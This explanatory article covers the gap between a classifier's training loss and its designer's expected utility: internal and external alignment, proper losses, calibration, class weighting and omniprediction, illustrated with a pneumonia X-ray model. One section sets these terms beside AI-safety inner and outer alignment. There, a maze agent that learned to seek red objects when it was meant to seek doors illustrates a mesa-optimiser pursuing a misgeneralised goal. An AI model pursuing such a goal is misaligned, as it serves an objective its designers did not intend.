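# Whether a trained model's loss function matches its designer's expected utility

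## The parts of a decision system and the two questions about it

A machine-learning decision system takes in data about a case and returns an action, such as a diagnosis for a patient or a verdict on a loan application. The system contains a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as it can on past examples. The designer, the person or organisation that builds the system, cares about how the actions turn out. Economists express that as a utility, a number for how good each action is in each true state of the world. A low loss often accompanies a high utility, but it can also accompany a low one, depending on the loss the designer picked, how much the model learned from the data, and the rule that turns the model's output into an action.

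In *Misaligned by Design* (November 2025), Autor, Caplin and two other economists split this problem into two questions. The first is whether training with a given loss yields a model that does as well as possible on that loss, which they called internal alignment. The second is whether the complete system gives the designer the highest expected utility, which they called external alignment. They reported cases in which writing the designer's own costs into the loss damaged both. The paper appeared in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper series, which is not peer reviewed.

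### The parts of the system

The running example is a system that gives advice on chest X-rays. The features, x, are the pixels of one X-ray. The outcome, y, is whether the patient has pneumonia. The model, f, turns the pixels into a probability of pneumonia, say 4 percent. A post-processing step, δ, then turns that probability into an action, a, such as "treat" or "send home". This step can be as simple as a threshold. The complete system, d, is the model followed by the post-processing, so d(x) = δ(f(x)).

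The division between model and post-processing is standard in practice. For example, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of the machine learning library scikit-learn, describes estimating the chance of rain as a statistical problem and deciding whether to take an umbrella as a decision problem.

Training requires X-rays with known outcomes. The loss ℓ(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty. A model can also lower that average by memorising the training images, so the designer sets some X-rays aside as test data and measures the loss on those. The average loss on the test data estimates the expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over all the cases the system could meet.

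Expected utility, E[u(d(X), Y)], is an average over the same cases, but it scores the action, while the loss scores the probability. Autor and colleagues leave open whose preferences u represents. They could be those of the doctors who use the advice, the hospital that buys the system or the software company that employs the engineer. In their example, a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, sending home a patient with a 4 percent chance of pneumonia has an expected harm of 0.04 × 99, or 3.96, and treating her has an expected harm of 0.96, so the hospital should treat her. The two are equal at a probability of 1 percent, so a designer with these preferences wants a threshold of 1 percent, rather than the 50 percent that would suit someone who considers both errors equally bad.

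### Losses that favour true probabilities

A threshold of 1 percent only makes sense if events the model gives a 1 percent probability happen about 1 percent of the time. Later arguments depend on two concepts that address this condition.

A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates the point with an event whose true probability is 0.7. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For this event, its expected value is 0.611 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Its expected value is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.25 for either of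 the others.

Absolute error lacks the property, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is 0.42 for the truthful prediction of 0.7 but 0.30 for a prediction of 1, so minimising it pushes the model towards false certainty. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, has a different flaw, because with a cut-off at 50 percent it gives predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score.

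Strictly proper losses are older than machine learning, and much of their theory was developed for weather forecasting and prediction markets. According to *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), the aim there was to give forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs. The same mathematics applies to a model, with the true frequencies in the data replacing the forecaster's beliefs.

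Calibration is a property of the predictions themselves. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the outcome occurs with frequency p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a spam filter that is not calibrated. Of 500 emails to which the filter gave a 0.95 probability of being spam, only 400 were spam, and of 500 to which it gave 0.05, 200 were. A designer who treated those probabilities as accurate would delete far more good mail than she expected to.

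A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Spam made up 60 percent of the emails in that example, so a filter that rated every email at 0.6 would be calibrated but would not separate spam from other email. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that a model compresses many features into a single score, that this can permanently discard information, and that calibration checks cannot detect this. Autor and colleagues call the true frequency of the outcome among cases that receive the same output the posterior. The posteriors show what the model has learned. In an informative model they lie far apart, some near 0 and some near 1.

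A model trained on a strictly proper loss may still need a separate calibration step, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also claims that such training makes one unnecessary. Strict propriety describes the minimum of the loss, and a model whose training ends above that minimum may be miscalibrated. Autor and colleagues accordingly list recalibration as one use of post-processing.

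### Internal and external alignment

External alignment holds if the loss produces a model that, combined with a decision rule, maximises the designer's expected utility. Internal alignment holds if training with the loss produces a model that minimises that loss. Autor and colleagues write "which maximizes that loss function", but the verb must be a slip, because a few paragraphs earlier they set the machine the problem of minimising expected loss, and in their own test a lower loss is better. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the usual convention that training maximises a reward and minimises a loss.

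The definition of external alignment also comes in two versions. The formal one uses the phrase "a decision rule", while the account of the X-ray example and the slides for Autor's MIT lecture, *Roy Models Part 2* (2026), require the optimal post-processing. The difference matters when a good model has a badly chosen threshold. Such a system serves its designer poorly, but she can fix it quickly by moving the threshold. If the best possible rule still gives poor results, the fault lies in the model and she has to retrain it.

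The phrase "as small as possible" is a harder ambiguity to resolve. It could refer to the loss from the best predictions conceivable from the features. For a given X-ray, the best prediction would be the true frequency of pneumonia among all patients whose X-rays look exactly like it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes how to split a proper loss into an avoidable part, which arises because the model is not optimal, and an irreducible part, which even the theoretically best model would incur because patients with the same image can differ in health. On this reading, internal alignment requires the avoidable part to be zero. Hardly any real model would meet that requirement, and nobody could verify that one did, because the true frequency for a particular image is unknown.

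On the other reading, the standard is the best that this kind of model can attain with this data and this method of training. This reading fits the purpose of the theory better. Autor and colleagues note that if a model could learn perfectly, the designer would only have to adjust its predictions afterwards, and the choice among the usual losses would hardly matter. The choice matters because learning is imperfect. But if the training loss is held fixed along with everything else, whatever training produces is the best attainable by construction, and internal alignment can never fail. So the training loss has to be free to vary while the scoring loss stays the same.

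To test internal alignment, Autor and colleagues train one model on a loss that contains the designer's costs (weighted training). They train another with the same architecture and data on an ordinary, unweighted loss, then rescale its probabilities with a formula that accounts for those costs (ex post weighting). They compute the weighted loss of both models on test data. If the rescaled model's loss is lower, weighted training did not reach the lowest attainable loss, so internal alignment has failed. The external test compares the same two models by the utility of the resulting classifications.

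This kind of comparison can reveal a failure but can't establish success, because a weighted model that outperforms the unweighted one might still do worse than an untested method. The paper's term "strength" of internal alignment can also mislead, because it refers to the improvement from switching to the unweighted loss, so a larger number means a worse failure.

All four combinations of the two properties can occur. The table gives an invented example of each, for a hospital that has the 99-to-1 costs and can set its threshold freely.

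| | External alignment holds | External alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal alignment holds** | The model reaches the lowest log loss that its data and architecture allow. The hospital treats every patient above 1 percent. | The designer trains on absolute error. No X-ray makes pneumonia more likely than not, so the lowest loss comes from a prediction of 0 for everyone. The hospital can only treat all patients or none. |
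| **Internal alignment fails** | The model outputs 30 percent for patients whose true rate is 10 percent, so a lower log loss was attainable. Both figures exceed 1 percent, and every patient gets the right treatment. | The engineer stops training too early. Many sick patients receive the same output as healthy ones, so the log loss is needlessly high and no threshold separates the two groups. |

In the lower-left example, large prediction errors can leave every decision unchanged, because an action depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. The model at the upper right minimizes its loss, but the loss is the wrong one. A designer can end up in the same cell with a strictly proper loss if she trains on a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome she cares about. The pneumonia models that Autor and colleagues trained with 99-to-1 weights belong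 at the lower right because, on average, they did worse than the rescaled models on both tests.

### Inner and outer alignment

Research on AI safety uses a similar-sounding pair of terms, inner and outer alignment, with different meanings. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to discuss models that are themselves optimisers. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues place image classifiers in the same category, because training optimises them for low error but they generally do no optimising of their own.

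Training might produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. The inner alignment problem is to close that gap, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended.

Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and its performance in these mazes doesn't show which. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the objective of reaching red things would navigate competently to the red objects. Its inner alignment has failed, but it could still be internally aligned in Autor and colleagues' sense, because it does as well as possible on its training objective over the kind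 of maze it was built for. An X-ray classifier that learned too little fails at internal alignment, but inner alignment doesn't apply to it because it contains no search and no objective of its own.

External alignment is a property of the system the designer actually has, with all the limits of its training, while outer alignment is a property of an objective under perfect learning. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a later post restating his definitions, Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", has acceptable aims. When a commenter asked which distribution the infinite data should come from, Hubinger replied that he needed only a model that gives the optimal answer on every input it ever actually receives. A loss with the right medical costs could therefore be outer aligned and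 still produce an externally misaligned system.

In an older scheme, Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective written into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). Outer alignment is how well the design specification matches the ideal one. External alignment is how well the revealed specification matches the ideal one, and internal alignment is how well the revealed specification matches the design one.

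Recent safety literature often uses other terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates misspecification with a failure of outer alignment but describes misgeneralisation only as related to inner misalignment.

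Autor and colleagues also use the words "inner" and "outer", but their use matches neither Hubinger's pair nor their own pair, internal and external alignment. They treat the classifier as if it carried out two tasks. The outer problem is to learn which X-rays go with which frequencies of pneumonia, and the inner problem is to choose what number to output for each frequency. Under a 99-to-1 weighted loss, for instance, the best output for a group of patients of whom one in twelve has pneumonia is 0.9. For Hubinger and colleagues, the outer problem is to write down the right objective, which doesn't involve learning. Learning doesn't belong to external alignment alone either, because a model that learns badly will usually do badly on both its loss and the designer's utility.

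Autor and colleagues offer the mapping as an analogy and say they do not claim that their classifier is a mesa-optimiser, a term they think better suited to reinforcement learning and language models. The two steps are a device for analysis. An observer can work out the frequencies by comparing a model's outputs with the patients' outcomes, but the network need not compute them. The analogy yields one usable check. If one in twelve of the patients who receive an output of 0.9 turns out to have pneumonia, and the other outputs fit the formula equally well, the model behaves as though it were pursuing its weighted loss. This check covers only the choosing task, so a model can pass it and still have learned very little about which patients are ill.

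## Theory: when a minimised loss yields the best decisions

Suppose training gives the hospital a correct probability of pneumonia, q, for every patient. The hospital can account for the harm of each kind of error in the cut-off or in the training loss. In theory, both lead to the same decision for every patient, provided the loss does not affect what the model learns.

### Costs in the threshold

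Let cFP be the cost of a false alarm and cFN the cost of a missed case. Treating a patient has an expected cost of (1 − q) × cFP, because treatment is a mistake only if she is healthy. Sending her home has an expected cost of q × cFN. Treatment is at least as good when the first amount is no larger than the second, which rearranges to:

q ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN)

With costs of 1 and 99, this gives the hospital's threshold of 0.01. A patient with a 5 percent chance of pneumonia has an expected cost of 4.95 if sent home and 0.95 if treated. For a patient with a 0.5 percent chance, the expected costs are 0.495 and 0.995, so the hospital should send her home, even though one in 200 such patients has pneumonia.

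Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also allowed correct decisions to have costs. The four costs then reduce to a single threshold, which depends on how much more treatment costs than no treatment when the patient is healthy and how much less it costs when she is ill.

Designers can easily misstate such costs. Elkan's example is a public data set of German loan applicants, which came with a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults and 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid. He objected that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so the 1 should appear as a profit on repaid loans. The mistake distorts the bank's totals when it compares different groups of customers, but it does not change the bank's decisions. Under either version, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above one in six, because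 the threshold depends only on the difference in cost between lending to a customer and refusing the same customer.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. The bank can use the same model of the probability of fraud for payments of different sizes, but it should refuse a $100 payment when that probability exceeds about 15 percent and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4 percent.

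### Costs in the loss

The alternative is class-weighted cross-entropy, which is log loss with the penalty for each case multiplied by a weight for its true class. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on its absence, an output of p for a patient with true probability q has an expected loss of:

−99q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 99q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the best output is 99q / (99q + 1 − q). With any number of classes, the best output for class y is w_y q_y / Σ w q, the class's probability times its weight, divided by the sum of those products over all classes.

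For the patient at 5 percent, the output is 4.95 / (4.95 + 0.95), or 0.84. For the patient at 0.5 percent, it is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.995), or 0.33. The numbers in these fractions are the expected costs from the threshold calculation, so the output is the expected cost of sending the patient home as a share of the two costs together. It passes 0.5 exactly when sending the patient home has the higher expected cost. Each patient therefore gets the same decision from a cut-off of 0.5 on the weighted outputs as from a cut-off of 0.01 on the true probabilities. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that the two designs have equal expected payoffs if the weights are in the same ratio as the costs.

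The costs have to be counted exactly once, either in the training weights or in the cut-off. If a hospital trains with 99-to-1 weights and also lowers its cut-off to 0.01, it will treat everyone whose true probability is above roughly 1 in 9,800. If it does neither, it will send home the patient whose probability is 5 percent.

Changing the mix of the training data has the same effect as changing the weights. Elkan proved that to make a classifier with a cut-off of p₀ behave like one with a cut-off of p*, the designer should multiply the number of negative examples by [p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 gives a factor of 1/99, so she would keep one healthy X-ray in 99.

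Engineers also often rebalance data because the disease is rare. If 1 percent of the training images show pneumonia, 99-to-1 weights make the two classes count equally. Autor and colleagues note that either reason could justify that ratio, and the resulting model is the same in both cases. An engineer who rebalances only because pneumonia is rare, and then keeps the usual cut-off of 0.5, is therefore, whether she means to or not, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

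### General utilities

With three or more classes there is no single threshold, and one weight per class cannot express that some wrong diagnoses do less harm than others. Autor and colleagues instead start from a utility u(a, y) for each combination of advice a and true class y. Their utility-weighted loss is:

ℓᵘ(p, y) = Σₐ u(a, y) ℓ(p, a)

When the true class is y, the loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary penalties for every class a. Each penalty is calculated as though a were the right answer, and its weight is proportional to how useful advice a would be. Class weighting is the special case in which only correct advice has any utility.

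Their Theorem 1 assumes that the ordinary loss ℓ is strictly proper, that no utility is negative and that every true class has some advice with positive utility. Write ū(a, q) for the expected utility of advice a when the class probabilities are q. Then exactly one output minimises the expected utility-weighted loss:

pₐ = ū(a, q) / Σ_b ū(b, q)

The highest output therefore belongs to the advice with the highest expected utility, and the designer only has to pick it.

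The proof changes the order of a sum. The expected utility-weighted loss adds up penalties over true classes and, within each class, over advice. Grouping the terms by advice instead gives Σₐ ū(a, q) ℓ(p, a). Dividing by the sum of the expected utilities ū(a, q) doesn't move the minimum, and it makes the weights on the penalties sum to one. The result is the expected ordinary loss when those weights are the true probabilities, and for a strictly proper loss its only minimum is where p equals those weights.

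The table shows an invented patient with a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, a 30 percent chance of bronchitis and a 50 percent chance of neither.

| Advice | Utility if pneumonia | Utility if bronchitis | Utility if neither | Expected utility | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for pneumonia | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.47 |
| Treat for bronchitis | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| Send home | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

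Pneumonia gets the highest output although it is the least likely of the three.

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change a designer's preferences, so Autor and colleagues regard the condition of positive utility as harmless. But the constant changes the model's outputs. Adding 10 to every entry in the table moves the outputs to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Their order is the same, but an error of two percentage points in one output could now reverse the decision. The theorem applies to a model that reaches the minimum of its loss. For a model that falls short, two sets of utilities that express the same preferences may lead to different decisions.

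### Origins of the equivalence

If training produces the same posteriors under every loss, weighting and thresholding lead to the same decisions, so a designer can choose whichever is more convenient. This is usually thresholding, because she can change the threshold without retraining.

Elkan argued that the balance of classes in the training data had little effect on the standard learning methods of 2001. A Bayesian classifier models healthy and sick patients separately, then combines the models with the base rate, the share of patients who are ill, so removing healthy examples changes only the base rate. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on whichever feature best separates the classes. Elkan proved that the choice of feature does not depend on the balance of classes under one splitting criterion, and argued that the balance usually has little effect under others.

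He found an exception in pruning, the step that cuts a tree back after it has grown. When one class is rare, a standard program often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class. He recommended training on the data as they are, preferably without pruning, and applying the costs to the estimated probabilities afterwards. He also warned that naive Bayesian classifiers tend to rank cases correctly but give overly extreme probabilities, so a designer may have to find the best threshold by trial. These arguments don't carry over to neural networks, which learn by following the slope of the loss and may learn different things when the weights on the training examples change.

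Economists had approached the question from the decision maker's side. Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, examined how a decision problem generates its own loss function for judging forecasts. Gans describes this loss as the utility a person gives up by acting on the forecast instead of perfect information. For the hospital, the loss is 1 if the forecast is 1 percent or more and the patient is healthy, 99 if the forecast is below 1 percent and she is ill, and zero otherwise. Granger and Machina also found that squared error, a standard loss in forecasting, implies restrictive and rather unrealistic preferences.

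This seems to favour putting the designer's costs into the loss. Gans accepts the argument when the forecasting method is fixed, because the loss then only ranks forecasts and selects actions, but he rejects it when the same loss also trains the model.

The hospital's decision-based loss would be hard to train on directly. It is flat on either side of 1 percent, so a training procedure that works in small steps has no slope to follow. Log loss has a slope everywhere. Autor and colleagues cite Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), who break down proper losses, such as log loss, into weighted sums of threshold losses like the hospital's, one for each ratio of costs. Training on log loss therefore penalises mistakes around every threshold, including 1 percent.

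### Recovering probabilities from weighted outputs

A hospital might acquire a model that someone else trained with 99-to-1 weights. Its outputs of 0.84 and 0.33 are not probabilities of illness, but the hospital can often convert them into probabilities. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) shows when this is possible.

Their condition, loss-calibration, holds if nobody could reduce the loss by replacing one output with another in every case that received it. Caplin and colleagues proved that this is true exactly when the model behaves as though it formed correct posteriors and then chose the loss-minimising output for each. For a strictly proper loss, loss-calibration is the same as ordinary calibration. Under a weighted loss, a loss-calibrated model is miscalibrated in a predictable way, which can be reversed by dividing each class's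 output by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, an output of 0.84 for pneumonia becomes 0.84/99, or 0.0085, while the 0.16 for its absence is unchanged. Rescaling then gives a 5 percent probability of pneumonia, which is the true probability.

Caplin and colleagues checked this on 112,120 chest X-rays, giving pneumonia 50, 90 or 99 percent of the total weight. Before correction, only the equally weighted outputs matched the observed rates of pneumonia. After correction, all three sets came close. They compared the rates by eye, on graphs that each divided patients into ten groups. They also averaged the outputs of 80 models for each image, which they think probably improved the match, so a single model might fit less well.

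The conversion also magnifies errors. With 99-to-1 weights, the model should output 0.990 for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 50 percent. If it outputs 0.985, the formula gives 40 percent, and if it outputs 0.995, the formula gives 67 percent. A hospital with a 1 percent threshold would treat her in either case, but the error could mislead a user who needed to know whether pneumonia was more likely than not.

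For general utilities, Autor and colleagues prove that a similar formula works if the table of utilities, treated as a matrix, has an inverse. Some reasonable tables have no inverse. Suppose two infections, A and B, respond equally well to the same treatments, so every piece of advice has the same utility for both. The best outputs then depend only on the combined probability of A and B. A patient with a 4 percent chance of A and a 1 percent chance of B gets the same outputs as a patient with the figures reversed, so no formula can recover their different probabilities from the outputs. If a drug that works only against A later appears, the hospital can measure how common A is among all patients with those outputs, but it would need further information to identify which of them are more likely to have it.

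### Calibration without information

Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative, as with the spam filter that rated every email at 0.6, and this can greatly increase the designer's costs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A model that gives everyone the base rate of 2 percent is calibrated. Since 2 percent is above the treatment threshold, the hospital treats everyone, which produces 980 false alarms at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 980. Another model, equally well calibrated, gives 18 percent to 100 patients, of whom 18 are ill, and 0.22 percent to the other 900, of whom 2 are ill. The hospital treats only the 100, which produces 82 false alarms, and misses two cases at a cost of 99 each, for a total of 280.

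Gans gives the general result for outcomes with two values. The expected utility of the best available action is a convex function of q, so spreading the posteriors further apart around the same average cannot reduce expected utility, whatever the decision. A base-rate model's posteriors have no spread, so it supports only a single policy for everyone.

### One predictor for many losses

A designer who wants to train a model first and weigh the consequences of decisions later needs more than calibration, but she cannot expect to know the true frequencies perfectly. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard between the two. They were considering how a single medical prediction could have many uses. A person's risk of having an infectious disease affects whether they should go for a walk and whether they should work in a nursing home, and these decisions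 have very different consequences. A future treatment may also have consequences that nobody can yet specify.

Their definition has three ingredients. L is a set of losses, each of which scores an action against an outcome. C is a comparison class, a set of rules that map features directly to actions, such as all linear rules. δ is a small allowance for error. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if for every loss ℓ in L there is a post-processing function k such that:

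E[ℓ(k(f(X)), Y)] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(c(X), Y)] + δ

The function k takes only the prediction as input, not the original features, while the competing rule c may be the best one in C for that particular loss. For each set of costs, an omnipredictor therefore does nearly as well as the best rule in C that the designer could have picked knowing those costs in advance.

Ordinary models can fail this test even on simple data. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.1 and 1, and a true probability of x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the designer should act when x₁ is at least x₂. If a missed case is nine times as bad, she should act when x₁ is at least one ninth of x₂. These two boundaries are lines with different slopes, and moving the threshold on a linear score shifts its boundary without changing the slope, so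 no single linear score can produce both. Recalibrating the score doesn't help, because patients who had the same score before will still have the same score afterwards. For a model this restricted, how bad each error is affects what the model should learn.

Gopalan and colleagues obtained omnipredictors through multicalibration, a condition from fairness research that requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. In their version, each rule in C must have at most a slight covariance with the outcome among cases that receive the same prediction. The base-rate model fails this condition because it gives every patient the same prediction, and any rule that picks out sick patients has a clear covariance with illness.

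They proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses whose slope stays within bounds. The argument takes a group of patients with the same prediction, p, and asks how much better a rule from C could do by treating them differently:

- Because the loss is convex, the rule would do no worse if it gave every sick patient in the group its average action for the sick, and every healthy patient its average action for the healthy.
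- Because the rule has almost no covariance with illness inside the group, those two averages are almost equal, so the rule does hardly better than one fixed action for everyone.
- The best fixed action for a group in which a share p is ill is the one that post-processing selects.

The proof shows why the guarantee depends on the comparison class. If C contains only crude rules, a crude predictor can meet the guarantee. Gopalan and colleagues constructed cases in which multicalibration for C does not give an omnipredictor for non-convex losses, or for rules that apply a cut-off to a member of C.

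According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), a later theorem covers non-convex losses and needs only calibration and multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average in each subgroup. Multicalibration for C already implies both conditions for C, so the later theorem can avoid the earlier counterexample only by requiring multiaccuracy for a larger collection than C.

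Continuous outcomes raise a further difficulty, because different losses are minimised by different summaries of the same distribution. The mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Gopalan and colleagues consider an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Its median is 0.83 and its mean is 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45). The median can't be computed from the mean alone, so an omnipredictor for such outcomes has to predict a distribution.

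Much of the work since 2025 concerns proper losses. The hospital's decision-based loss is proper because reporting the true probability always leads to the right treatment. It is not strictly proper, because many other forecasts lead to the same treatment. The same holds for the loss from any other choice based on a probability. A proper loss already includes the decision rule, so the best post-processing is to leave the prediction unchanged, as *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) points out. A predictor that does well on every bounded proper loss therefore suits every user whose decisions have bounded losses.

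When outcomes have two values, training one predictor to serve many losses can take only modestly more data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) uses as its benchmark an excess loss that shrinks in proportion to √(V/n), where n is the number of examples and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the comparison class is. No method can beat this rate in general, because achieving accuracy alone already requires that much data. At that rate, halving the excess loss takes four times as much data. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) reports that researchers have since developed near-optimal algorithms for broad classes of losses.

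With more classes, the known guarantees require many more examples. The same paper cites a result by Hu and colleagues that needs roughly ε^−(K+1) examples, where K is the number of classes and ε is the permitted excess loss. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.1 requires about a thousand examples for two classes, a million for five and a hundred billion for ten. These counts apply to one method and a very broad set of losses, so narrower sets may need far fewer examples.

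Forecasters face another obstacle when they must predict cases one at a time without knowing what comes next. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) explains that proper losses can jump at any threshold, as the hospital's does at 1 percent, so a forecaster who prepares for a fixed list of thresholds can't, in general, cover every proper loss.

Computation is also a constraint, and *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) names efficient learning as the key challenge. Gopalan and colleagues' method needs a procedure that can find a rule slightly better than guessing whenever C contains a good one. They also doubt that the usual shortcut, fitting a logistic regression and post-processing its output, gives comparable guarantees when the true frequencies do not follow the logistic form. A hospital that trains a network on log loss and then sets a threshold is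 using the same approach, and it cannot assume that its network is an omnipredictor.

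## Theory: how the loss changes what the model learns

Weighting the loss and moving the threshold lead to the same decisions only if training produces the same posteriors either way. Changing a neural network's loss can change which patients it tells apart. Autor and colleagues work out how much a weighted loss falls when the posteriors improve. Gans works out which posteriors training would produce if better ones were harder to reach. Both conclude that weighting the loss can make a model learn less, but the argument holds only under conditions that common choices of weights do not meet.

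### Choosing an output and learning a posterior

The split that Autor and colleagues make between learning the posteriors and choosing an output for each one rests on what they call the learning identity:

E[ℓ(P, Y)] = E[ℓ̄(P, Q)]

Here P is the model's output, Q is the posterior among patients who receive that output, and ℓ̄(p, q) is the expected penalty for an output of p when the true probabilities are q. The identity holds whether or not the model is calibrated, because the average over all patients equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size.

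Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for 120 patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia. The average log loss is 2.12. Replacing 0.9 with the true frequency, one in twelve, lowers the loss to 0.29, and no other single number does better. The model can lower it further only by giving patients who are more likely to have pneumonia a higher output than the rest.

The amount left over once every group has its best output is the residual learning loss:

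ℓ̃ᵘ(q) = ℓ̄ᵘ(pᵘ(q), q)

where pᵘ(q) is the best output for posterior q under the utility-weighted loss. For ordinary log loss with two classes, the residual is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its peak of 0.693 at a probability of 50 percent.

Proposition 2 of Autor and colleagues describes the shape of this function. Under the conditions of their Theorem 1, it is concave (it bends only downwards) and has a slope everywhere. Its slope with respect to the probability of class y is the penalty that the best output incurs when y is the true class:

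∂ℓ̃ᵘ/∂q_y = ℓᵘ(pᵘ(q), y)

The proof uses the fact that the expected loss of any fixed output is linear in q. The residual loss at each q is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave. By Theorem 1, only one output is best at each q, so only one line touches the residual loss curve there, and the curve has the same slope as that line. A small change in q also changes the best output, but this has no first-order effect on the loss because the output was already optimal.

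### How a heavy weight flattens the residual loss

For class-weighted log loss, the slope is −w_y ln p_y, where w_y is the weight on class y and p_y is the best output for it. Raising the weight on pneumonia increases this slope directly, but also reduces it by pushing the best output towards 1, where the logarithm is close to zero. If pneumonia had all the weight, the best output would be 1 for every patient. The residual loss would then be zero whatever the posterior, so learning to tell patients apart would not reduce it.

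Weights of 99 to 1 come close to this over most of the range. The best output is 0.917 for a patient whose true probability is 10 percent, 0.990 at 50 percent and 0.999 at 90 percent. In a group split equally between patients at 10 percent and patients at 90 percent, separating the two kinds lowers the average unweighted log loss by 0.368. It lowers the weighted loss by only 0.017, with weights of 1.98 on pneumonia and 0.02 on its absence so that they sum to 2, as the unweighted penalties do.

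This reward depends on the curvature of the residual loss, or how sharply it bends, and cannot be measured by the slope alone. Splitting a group lowers the average loss by more when the curve bends more between the two new posteriors. The posteriors must average to the base rate, so a model that moves some patients' posteriors up has to move others down. For the same reason, Gans notes, adding a straight line to the residual loss does not change which posteriors are best.

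Autor and colleagues conclude that weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but a weaker one for learning. However, their weighted curve is steeper than the unweighted one at extreme probabilities, so they note that weighted training could conceivably be best where the early stages of learning are very easy. They also argue that multiplying all the weights by a constant would not help, because an engineer would have to shrink the training steps to match and the two changes would cancel.

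### Which lost distinctions cost the hospital

A flatter loss does harm only if the model fails to learn something the designer needs. For a hospital that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and so acts when the risk exceeds 1 percent, the only valuable distinctions are between risks above that threshold and risks below it.

Suppose two groups of equal size have pneumonia rates of 0.2 percent and 3 percent. If the model separates them, the hospital sends the first group home at an expected cost of 0.198 per patient and treats the second at 0.97, for an average of 0.584. If the model merges them, everyone has a probability of 1.6 percent, so the hospital treats them all and the average cost rises to 0.984. If the rates are instead 3 percent and 20 percent, the hospital treats both groups either way, so merging them leaves the average cost at 0.885.

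The table compares these costs with the rise in each loss, again with weights of 1.98 and 0.02.

| Groups merged | Hospital's average cost | Rise in log loss | Rise in weighted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 3% | from 0.584 to 0.984 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 |
| 3% and 20% | 0.885 in both cases | 0.0393 | 0.0078 |

Unweighted log loss penalises the harmless merger about five times as heavily as the harmful one, while the weighted loss penalises them almost equally. Weighting removes four-fifths of the reward for learning the distinction this hospital can't use, but less than a tenth of the reward for learning the one it needs.

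It would matter to a designer if the relative harm of the two errors later changed. Suppose a treatment with worse side effects makes a missed case only nine times as bad as a false alarm, which raises the threshold for treatment to 10 percent. The hospital should now send home the patients at 3 percent and treat those at 20 percent, for an average harm of 0.535, counting a false alarm as 1. A model that had merged the two groups would put every patient at 11.5 percent, so the hospital would treat them all and the average harm would be 0.885.

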